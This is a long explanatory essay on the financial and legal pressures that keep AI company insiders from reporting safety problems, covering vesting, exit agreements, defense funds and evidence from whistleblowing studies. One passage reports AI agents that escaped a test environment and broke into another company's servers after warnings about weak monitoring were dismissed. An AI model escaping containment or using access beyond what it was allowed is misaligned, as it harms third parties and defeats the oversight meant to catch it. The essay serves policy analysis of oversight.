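# How legal costs, rewards and defense funds affect whether AI company insiders report safety problems

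## Who bears the cost when an employee reports a safety problem

Whistleblowing at an AI company means telling a manager, a government body or the press about a safety problem that the company has not made public. Whistleblowers are insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors, or outside testers with non-public knowledge of the company's work. Some employers retaliate against insiders for disclosures, for example by dismissing or demoting them, suing them or taking away their company shares. Fear of retaliation keeps some insiders quiet. Lawmakers and charities have tried to change this through lawsuits for damages, government rewards for information and funds that pay legal bills.

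Insiders are unusually valuable because outsiders know little about AI companies' systems. At a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose models, the people who built a model are often the only ones who can identify its risks, as Bullock and Arnold argued in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), says employees can detect risks significantly better than a regulator could. AIWI campaigns for whistleblower protections, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point is hard to dispute because AI companies are secretive.

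Part of the cost comes from leaving the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the frontier AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI and said so in a post that drew more than 115 million views. He had been there four months, and Anthropic's employees had to stay six before their stock vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Employees earn shares or options over time through vesting, and normally lose any unvested equity when the job ends, whether they quit or are fired. Coxon therefore left with no Anthropic stock. His is a fairly mild case, because nobody retaliated against him and he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Vested equity, which already belongs to the employee, can be at risk too. Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million of it in doubt when he left OpenAI in 2024 without promising not to criticize the company. AIWI puts that sum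 at 85% of his family's net worth.

A company has far more resources for the same dispute. It has lawyers on staff or on retainer, and many firms carry insurance that pays for defending and settling employment claims. It can also prepare before anyone complains. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, recommends stronger AI governance and better evidence for whatever a company claims about its AI. A large employer will have many disputes with staff over the years and can average its wins and losses, while the employee will probably have only one. The company also has a reason to spend more on a case than the amount at stake, because other employees will draw conclusions from the result.

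A warning can benefit the public but leave the insider who gives it worse off financially, as an invented example shows. Suppose a warning has a 1% chance of preventing $1 billion of damage, for an expected value of $10 million. Divided among 340 million Americans, including the insider, that is about three cents each. Suppose also that the insider has a 30% chance of suffering retaliation that would cost $2 million. The insider's household bears the entire expected loss, which is $600,000. The warning is worth roughly seventeen times its expected cost, but an insider who considered only their own finances would keep quiet.

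Some people speak up anyway, out of conscience or because they fear the harm themselves. But comparing an employee's own costs and benefits also leaves out their colleagues, who may own shares in the company and want the launch to go ahead. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats self-censorship as a particular worry when the whole staff gains from a model's release or a rise in the company's market value.

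### Where a disclosure can go

An insider's risk depends a good deal on whom they tell. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), whistleblower protections tend to apply only when the reported issue qualifies and the person followed an established reporting procedure. Someone who gives a true and important warning to the wrong recipient may have no legal claim.

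An internal report goes to a manager, a hotline, a compliance office or the board. It rarely breaches any duty of secrecy, and California law protects it if it concerns a qualifying subject. Yet many insiders do not know, understand or trust their employer's internal channels, according to interviews described in *Call on AI companies*. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Giving someone a duller project or a smaller bonus costs an employer almost nothing, and the employee will struggle to prove that the report was the reason.

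Even when a company fires an employee who raised a safety concern, the reason can be unclear. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

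Even when employees can safely report a problem internally, the report may achieve nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats that cites The New York Times, as summarized in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

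Reports to a government body usually have the strongest legal protection. Anti-retaliation laws, which let a person claim reinstatement or money after an employer punishes them for a protected disclosure, commonly name regulators and law enforcement as proper recipients. Some officials also accept anonymous reports, including New York's attorney general, who in September 2026 urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

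An insider who takes this route first has to learn whether the law covers their concern, which agency qualifies to receive the report, and which documents they may safely copy. AIWI advises getting a lawyer before taking any visible step, including an internal one, so legal bills can begin before the employer knows anything has happened.

Employees have the least legal protection when they go public, whether they tell journalists, outside safety groups or everyone at once. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California law protects people who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press.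 He thought it probably should not protect the second group (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

The facts remain in dispute. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", while the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports him saying that talking to METR was his job. If he is right, an insider can go from doing authorized work to making an unprotected disclosure while talking to the same people, and the company has a large say in which conversations count as authorized. The three also feared that how OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had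 discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

There is a real argument for protecting public disclosure less than other reports. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor. AIWI would protect public disclosure only where reports through other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. That seems a sensible compromise, though an insider would have to judge whether those conditions held before speaking publicly, and a court would later review that judgment.

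The company can also sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement by sharing company information. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee would still have to pay for a defense. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a suit can deter people even if the suit would fail. Many people therefore speak anonymously. In AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, 16 of the 30 anonymous cases from the year to February 2026 concerned AI safety. AIWI selected the cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such disclosures are.

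### What money can do

Money can compensate an insider for a loss after it has happened, reward them for the information, or cover their costs as they arise. They might need more than one of these.

Insiders who suffer retaliation can recover their losses mainly by suing. In the invented example, if the insider had a 40% chance of winning back the full $2 million after retaliation, the expected loss would fall from $600,000 to $360,000, not counting lawyers' fees or the years of waiting. Such remedies typically arrive only after the person has won, which AIWI identifies as a weakness in the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers. AIWI proposes letting courts order interim relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred.

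Few employees can pay a lawyer by the hour through a long case. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the client's winnings and gets no fee if the case fails. This lets people without savings sue, but lawyers look for cases with good odds and large damages. Fee-shifting makes a losing employer pay the employee's lawyers, so lawyers are more willing to take a strong case over a modest sum. Neither arrangement covers the employee's living expenses during the case.

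Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The employee loses the chance of a jury, and the employer keeps the dispute largely out of public view. Publicity is one of the few ways an individual can put pressure on a large company, so losing it can weaken a claim even when the arbitrator is fair.

In a reward program, the government pays a person a share of the money it recovers because of their information. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of what the suit recovers. In both cases, the payment depends on how much is recovered, not on how much the insider lost. An insider could become rich without losing their job, or lose everything and get nothing. If the insider in the example had a 5% chance of any reward, the reward would have to be $12 million to offset the expected loss of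 $600,000.

A legal-defense fund is a charity or pool of money that pays the legal costs of people who make disclosures, as those costs arise. Contract terms can provide some of the same protection, for example a company's binding promise not to cancel vested equity because of criticism. A fund that paid $100,000 of legal bills whenever retaliation occurred would cut the expected loss in the example by only $30,000, but that figure leaves out the benefit of getting the money early. An insider whose wealth is in shares they cannot freely sell may be unable to pay a lawyer when the bills arrive, and may then accept a poor settlement of a good claim. Early funding can therefore increase the amount the insider recovers from a later lawsuit.

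### Why AI is a hard case

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on June 4, 2024, was the first prominent public statement of the problem. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. The group complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

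They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement against risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
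- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety and security committee. Both are internal channels, so the reply did not address the complaint that insiders had nobody else to tell. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

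Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical to show a gap in the legal protection of employees who report safety problems. A company learns from a routine safety test that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. It is quite uncertain whether the company has broken the law, though a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. An employee who reported the results in confidence to a government agency might have had no legal recourse if the company then fired them.

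Lawmakers have since closed only a little of this gap. California's frontier AI law protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical cyberattacks would fall well short of the dollar figure.

US law already has a broader test for federal employees, who can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without identifying a broken law. Supporters want to extend this protection to AI companies' staff. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cautions that such a danger may be difficult to prove for powerful AI, because experts disagree about the risks and it is hard to predict when they will appear. Sayidali and colleagues are more optimistic, because courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before reporting.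 Both could be right, since an engineer with a failed safety test has something specific to report, while Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. Bullock and Arnold accept that the main federal bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

The same gap limits the insider's sources of money. If no law protects the report, the insider has no retaliation claim to take to a contingency-fee lawyer. If the company has broken no law, the government can't collect a fine and share it as a reward. Misleading public statements, like those in the hypothetical, may be the most promising exception, because a company can break the law by lying about a danger that is itself lawful. A defense fund or a contract term can help even when no law was broken, but then someone other than a court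 has to decide which warnings deserve the money.

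## Estimating what a disclosure would cost an AI company employee

A defense fund or a reward can be worth a great deal to one insider and almost nothing to a colleague, because the two have different things to lose. A simple rule helps to compare them. Someone who weighs only their own gains and losses, counting their conscience among the gains, will report if

a·R + m > r·(W + E) + F

where:

- a is the chance of receiving an award for the information;
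- R is the size of that award after lawyers' fees and tax;
- m is the worth the person puts on reporting, in dollars, including the harm they hope to prevent (it can be negative for someone who would feel they had betrayed their colleagues);
- r is the chance of retaliation;
- W is lost earnings, meaning the gap between what the old job would have paid and what the person earns instead;
- E is the equity at risk, which may be much less than all the equity the person owns;
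- F is the legal fees the person has to pay.

F is outside the brackets because an insider's legal bills can begin before any retaliation. W and E are the full losses, without subtracting anything a court might later award.

### Two invented employees

Take a researcher with a large equity grant and a contractor with none. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Researcher | Contractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
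| Chance of retaliation (r) | 40% | 40% |
| Lost earnings (W) | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Equity at risk (E) | $4 million | $0 |
| Legal fees (F) | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected cost | $1.915 million | $99,000 |
| Share of that cost a fund would remove by paying all legal fees | about 4% | about 76% |

The researcher's expected cost is 40% of $4.6 million, or $1.84 million, plus legal fees. Without an award, the researcher would report only if they valued doing so at more than $1.9 million, and a fund that paid every legal bill would barely lower that figure. The contractor would have to value reporting at $99,000, or only $24,000 with the fund.

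The researcher would also need a much larger reward than the contractor. If each had a 5% chance of an award and put no other value on reporting, the researcher would need about $38 million after fees and tax, and the contractor about $2 million.

The researcher's 4% doesn't depend much on the details. R is an after-tax figure, so strictly W and E should be too, but if tax took 40% of both, the fund's share would be only 6%. The contractor's 76% is less certain because it assumes that the whole $75,000 in fees falls due even if the employer doesn't retaliate. If the fees arose only after retaliation, the contractor's expected cost would be $54,000 and the fund would remove 56% of it.

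Both cases also assume that the employer doesn't sue over trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. Defending such a suit can cost far more than $75,000 if it involves expert witnesses and a trial. If F were $1 million, a round number chosen for illustration, the expected cost would rise to $1.024 million for the contractor and $2.84 million for the researcher. The fund would remove 98% of the contractor's cost and 35% of the researcher's. A fund that defends people against company lawsuits can therefore matter even to insiders with a lot of equity.

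Most insiders will presumably never face such a suit. If the chance were 10%, and the $1 million came on top of the original $75,000, the expected F would be $175,000. The fund would then remove 88% of the contractor's cost and 9% of the researcher's. But a contractor who is sued must pay for the whole defense or give in, so a promise to cover it is probably worth more to them than its expected value of $100,000. F does not include any damages a court might order, which would add to the cost.

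### What AI company staff earn and own

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings give unusually good figures for W and E. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the company's average compensation cost per employee was $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

Most of the quarterly total of $1.7 billion is stock. The total covers salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll tax and equity for about 5,300 employees, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. The stock portion was $1.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The rest comes to around $475,000 a year per employee. The invented researcher's $600,000 of lost earnings is thus roughly fifteen months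 of the average employee's non-stock compensation, which seems reasonable for someone who is out of work for a while and then takes a lower-paying job.

Equity is much harder to estimate. Companies usually record stock awards at their value on the grant date, so the accounting cost can be far below what the awards are worth after the share price rises. Anthropic's final prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. EconoTimes calculated that these were worth $232.5 billion at the offering price of $83, or about $43.9 million per worker (*Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). Option holders must pay an average of $2.91 per share to exercise their options, which lowers the figure by only about $1 million per worker.

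Early employees hold so much that the average overstates what a typical employee has. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites estimates from the website Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and that 600 early ones had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the number of early employees with more than $100 million at 400 or more. If about half the staff have over $10 million, the median is probably near that figure, which is less than a quarter of the average.

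By that standard, the invented researcher's $4 million is modest. With $10 million at risk, the expected cost would be $4.3 million, and a fund that paid $75,000 of legal fees would cover less than 2% of that. But E includes only what an employee could lose, so it leaves out shares they have sold or hold freely in a brokerage account, which the company largely can't reach.

Unvested equity belongs in the estimate of what a disclosure would cost, and many Anthropic employees probably have a lot of it. The company's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four in five of them had been there for less than two years. Such an employee could look rich in a newspaper's estimate of their wealth and still lose most of the money if Anthropic fired them.

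### Vesting, lock-ups and tender offers

Vesting gives an insider a reason to wait. If a large block of shares vests in March, an insider who reports a problem in February puts the whole block at risk and could avoid that by waiting until April. But shares often vest in installments, so by April the next block may be only weeks away. An insider can therefore have a good financial reason to delay at almost any time, and if they do, the public gets the warning late or never.

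Someone who leaves may also have to decide quickly whether to exercise vested options, since companies often give leavers only a limited time to do so. At Anthropic's average option price, exercising 100,000 options would cost $291,000 and yield shares worth $8.3 million at the offering price. The employee might also owe tax on the gain. Raising that money is easy if they can sell some of the shares at once and very hard otherwise.

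Until recently, Anthropic's staff had no ordinary way to sell their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, confirms that its main class of shares had no public market before its public offering. Employees of private companies instead rely on tender offers, organized sales whose terms the company largely controls. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a company can use this control to make employees sign broad confidentiality agreements.

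Some employees choose to keep their shares. In Anthropic's tender offer of early 2026, staff sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. They may have expected a higher price later, and those who waited for the listing probably did well. Keeping the shares also left more of their wealth tied to the company.

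A listing removes much of this leverage, but only gradually, because lock-up agreements stop existing shareholders from selling for a set time after a company goes public. Directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million Anthropic shares on the first trading day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That is equal to about a ninth of the shares under employee options and stock units. Further releases, which also cover other investors, follow on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, and then in stages after each earnings report over the next year.

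A lock-up only delays a sale, and it normally binds former employees as well as current ones. It can discourage disclosure because the share price may fall before the holder can sell. Suppose the researcher also had $4 million of vested shares under lock-up, and news of a safety problem lowered the price by 5%. The researcher would lose $200,000 even if nobody retaliated, which is more than twice the legal fees in the example. The rule omits this loss, but one could subtract it from m. Selling before reporting is a dangerous way to avoid the loss, because trading on important information that the public doesn't have can be a crime.

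Ordinary price movements can be larger than that. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.30 on their second, a fall of 9%. A holding worth $4 million at the first close had lost about $365,000 by the second, nearly five times the $75,000 in legal fees. Any estimate of E for someone at a listed AI company may be badly out of date within a week.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

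In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had been using equity to keep former employees quiet. Staff had agreed in their equity paperwork to sign a "general release" when they left, a term that usually means a waiver of legal claims. But the document OpenAI gave them also forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of her report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

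The deadlines made it hard to get advice. Piper wrote in a second article, quoted at length in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* (2024), that the termination documents expired after seven days in two cases Vox reviewed. Most departing employees signed. One man declined and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then switched from warning that it could cancel his equity to telling him that it could prevent him from selling it. In a private company that can be nearly as bad, since an owner who can never sell the shares can't turn them into cash.

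Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticize OpenAI when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. By AIWI's figures, losing his vested equity, nearly $2 million, would have left his family with about $350,000. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI*, an account of that spring's departures, that Kokotajlo remained under a nondisclosure agreement and so still couldn't say everything he knew.

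OpenAI retreated once the terms became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, even from people who refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Within days, leaked documents cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI said it was changing its paperwork and releasing former employees from the harshest obligations. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the retreat and say the law offered little protection.

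If Altman was right that OpenAI never took back any equity, a record of actual clawbacks would show no losses, but most of the people who received the threat still signed. Estimates of E should therefore reflect whether an employee thinks the company might take the shares. Someone with a week to decide and no lawyer has little basis for assuming it won't.

When the agreements came to light, Jelle Donders, a commenter quoted by thezvi, suggested guaranteeing the legal fees of former OpenAI safety staff who broke their nondisclosure agreements. Judging by the rule, this would have done little for someone who still had as much equity to lose as Kokotajlo did. A 40% chance of losing $2 million, plus $75,000 in legal fees, gives an expected cost of $875,000, of which the guarantee would cover about 9%. The guarantee would have been worth more to people who had already lost or sold their shares,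 or who mainly feared a lawsuit.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up equity without any threat from the company when he left Anthropic in September 2026. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the listing on November 19. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

Because he resigned, his loss was certain and did not depend on the chance of retaliation. He also could not expect a reward, because he was warning about where competition might lead and had no wrongdoing to report. For him, the rule reduces to whether m was larger than the pay and equity he gave up. A short wait would have secured his first shares, so he lost those by speaking early. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

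His remaining shares in OpenAI gave him a financial interest, but his warning was aimed at that company as well. He had spent three years at the two companies combined, and Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as writing that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". If the warning had hurt OpenAI's valuation, he would also have lost money on his shares.

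Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post, so at least some people will voice broad worries while still working there. Coxon has kept campaigning. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

His case and Kokotajlo's show that some people value speaking out very highly, but not how common such people are, because colleagues who made the same calculation and stayed quiet didn't make the news.

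### Where the rule can mislead

The rule counts every dollar equally, but losing $2 million hurts a family with $2.35 million far more than a family with $40 million. Economists often model this by assuming that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a 40% chance of losing $2 million is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.25 million for the first family and about $810,000 for the second. The second figure is close to the expected loss of $800,000 (40% of $2 million). The rule therefore understates the cost for people with most of their savings in one company's shares.

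Whether an employee needs a defense fund also depends on their wealth. An early Anthropic employee with $100 million could easily pay a legal bill of $75,000, or even $1 million, once they could sell some of their shares. If such a person stays silent, legal fees are unlikely to be the reason. A recent hire whose shares have not vested may be unable to pay for a long case, even with a high salary.

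People can also be wrong about r. Some threats, such as confidentiality agreements, frighten insiders more than they should. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The office found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Well-publicized firings may have a similar effect. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, insiders may well have raised their estimates of r, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

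For the researcher, such misjudgments matter far more than legal fees. The researcher's expected cost is $535,000 at a 10% chance of retaliation and $3.755 million at 80%, while the contractor's rises only from $81,000 to $123,000. Lowering r by less than two percentage points would save the researcher as much as a fund that paid the entire $75,000. If the fear is exaggerated, the most useful help might be an hour with a lawyer who can explain which threats are empty. If it is accurate, the lawyer may confirm that staying quiet is safer. Survey estimates of how often employers retaliate depend heavily on who is surveyed.

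Other AI companies might refuse to hire someone known for making disclosures, and few of them would admit it. In principle, W should include the resulting loss of pay. If the researcher could find only a job that paid $225,000 a year less and stayed there for five years, W would be over $1.1 million instead of $600,000. But the frontier AI industry has few employers, so the researcher might lose the chance to do the work at all, and that loss has no set dollar value. Funding could conceivably make hiring harder still. Tristan Wegner, another commenter whom thezvi quotes, replied to the proposal to guarantee legal fees that it might make companies less willing to hire people who openly worry about AI risk.

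Outside testers face a version of the same problem. An unpaid academic has no salary or equity to lose, so under the rule their expected cost is F alone. But testers depend on access to a model that only the company has, and a fund can't restore that access if they lose it. Sayidali and colleagues warn that the company can revoke testers' access or suspend their accounts when they find something inconvenient.

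A foreign employee whose visa depends on the job may have only weeks after a dismissal to find a new employer or leave the country. The dollar value of losing the right to stay is hard to estimate, but one can calculate how large it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the contractor valued reporting at $150,000, well above the expected cost of $99,000. Given a 40% chance of retaliation that ended their right to stay, they would keep quiet if they valued staying at more than about $128,000. If a fund paid the legal fees, that threshold would rise to $315,000. Someone whose partner and children are settled in the country might value staying at more than either amount.

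## Whether people report more when it costs them less

If insiders weigh potential losses as the decision rule assumes, some who now keep quiet should report problems when they would lose less by doing so. This is hard to test because job security isn't randomly assigned and there is no record of the reports people decide not to make. Economists have instead studied what happens when a government changes how much workers lose when their jobs end.

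### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

The closest evidence is in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), which studies large increases in unemployment insurance, the temporary weekly payments American states make to people who lose their jobs. After an increase, workers have less to fear from dismissal. In terms of the rule, W falls and everything else stays roughly the same. Lawmakers presumably don't raise benefits to encourage whistleblowing, so the increases work as a natural experiment.

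Heese and Pérez-Cavazos counted the workplace safety complaints that employees filed with the regulator about each facility. When benefits rose, so did complaints, violations and penalties. The rise in violations suggests that at least some of the extra complaints pointed to real problems, although the average complaint could still have become weaker.

The effects were concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation seemed more likely. The rule predicts this because benefits help only people who lose their jobs. An extra $5,000 of benefits is worth $500 to someone with a 10% chance of dismissal and $2,000 to someone with a 40% chance.

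Of the studies here, this one is closest to the situation of an AI company insider. The complaints were about physical danger and went to a government body, and the change in benefits did not reward people for complaining. Research on rewards tends to concern fraud. For example, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that larger incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act.

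Other factors could explain part of the result. States may raise benefits when their economies are changing, and accidents can rise and fall with the amount of work. A government that favors generous benefits may also inspect workplaces more closely. Better benefits might make workers less careful, which would produce real violations. The concentration in certain firms makes a statewide inspection campaign a less likely explanation, because a campaign should have raised complaints more evenly. But this evidence isn't conclusive, since firms with poor controls probably have more hazards to complain about.

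### Harassment charges after a benefit cut

*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines a change in the opposite direction. In July 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 a week for 26 weeks to $350 a week for 20, which lowered the most a person could collect from about $14,000 to $7,000. The state also made benefits harder to get. The paper looks at sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination.

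Dahl and Knepper expected victims with more to lose to come forward only with stronger cases. Before the cut, 21% of North Carolina's charges had merit, meaning the employer settled or the EEOC found reasonable cause. The share then rose 6.7 percentage points relative to other Southern states, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. That estimate is based on 9,953 charges and appears in the online appendix to the final version of their paper, which the *American Economic Review* published in March 2026.

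The number of charges barely changed, which is a problem for a study of underreporting. Dahl and Knepper argue that victims put up with more before filing, while employers, who had less reason to fear a charge, allowed more harassment. This is plausible, but nobody observed either change, and their effects on the number of charges would have had to roughly cancel out.

They estimate that workers filed 307 fewer charges than they otherwise would have, compared with 778 actually filed. The drop is about 4% for each $1,000 cut from the maximum benefit. The calculation assumes that every missing charge would have failed, which keeps the estimate low. But if that assumption were true, the EEOC would have lost only weak cases. The rise in violations that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found is therefore better evidence that lowering costs brings in useful reports.

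North Carolina alone is also weak evidence for a specific estimate. Six other states made smaller cuts, averaging about $2,000. Charges in Georgia followed a similar pattern to North Carolina's, but results in the other five states were less consistent.

The sums are small. An EEOC charge brought in about $6,000 on average, less than the $7,000 that North Carolina took away from people who had used their full benefits. If Dahl and Knepper are right, a modest payment soon after a dismissal can matter to low- and middle-income workers at least as much as the compensation they might eventually win.

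### Legal protection outside the laboratory and inside it

Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, but many states have adopted an exception that forbids firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that the exception led to substantially fewer injuries and explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Statutory protections also improved safety, but only where employers faced strong enough penalties for violating them. Because the exception also covers compensation claims, the improvement can't all be attributed to whistleblowing.

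Laboratory experiments can show how many people stayed silent and how many reports were false, which field data can't, because the experimenter sees every choice. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes an experiment with 600 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule for profit at a third party's expense, an employee chose whether to report, and a prosecutor chose whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the employee had protection. Some employees were so unproductive that the employer would gain by replacing them even if they hadn't reported.

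The table gives results for three versions of the game. "True reports" is the share of employees who reported when the employer had broken the rule, and "false reports" is the share who reported when it had not.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reports, productive employees | 64% | 89% | 80% |
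| True reports, unproductive employees | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| False reports, productive employees | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| False reports, unproductive employees | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Misconduct by employers of productive employees | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| Misconduct by employers of unproductive employees | 38% | 39% | 20% |

Protection brought in more true reports, but it also gave unproductive employees a way to keep their jobs by making a false one. Prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share, and misconduct did not fall. (The apparent rise from 42% to 56% could be chance.)

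Protecting only confirmed reports prevented most false reports and reduced true ones only slightly. In real life, that rule could leave an honest employee unprotected for years while a court decides. It also depends on accurate investigations. In another version, where investigations missed 30% of misconduct, employers committed misconduct more often than when investigations were perfect.

Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, ran a smaller experiment with 147 students, in which a manager could embezzle money and then decide whether to trust the employee with a joint investment. They tested immunity, which stopped the manager from taking money from an employee who had reported. Immunity raised true reports from 72% to 87% and false ones from 13% to 31%, while embezzlement fell from 41% to 24%. Adding anonymity reduced embezzlement to 8%, but more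 than half of employees were then willing to make a false report.

Misconduct fell in this experiment but not in Hamburg's other one, probably because every report here triggered an investigation. The game had no prosecutor who could ignore weak reports. Managers may also have learned from earlier rounds that employees would report them, since immunity always came in the second half of a session.

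Stronger protection also damaged cooperation, though this result is less certain. When employees could report anonymously, 34% of managers trusted their employee. When employees also had immunity, the share fell to 17%, but only 19 managers played that version. Managers seem to have treated silence about embezzlement as a sign of loyalty, and strong protection left little embezzlement for employees to stay silent about. The public has little reason to regret losing that kind of trust, though an AI company might.

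The false reports are the more serious concern for a funder. A legal-defense fund is less likely to encourage them than a law that blocks dismissal, because a fund pays for a lawyer and can't save a weak employee's job. A fund can also look at documents before it agrees to pay, whereas every report in the Hamburg experiment looked the same to the prosecutor. A fund could still do harm if it took on so many poor cases that regulators stopped paying attention to the people it supports.

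### Silence clauses and what employees know

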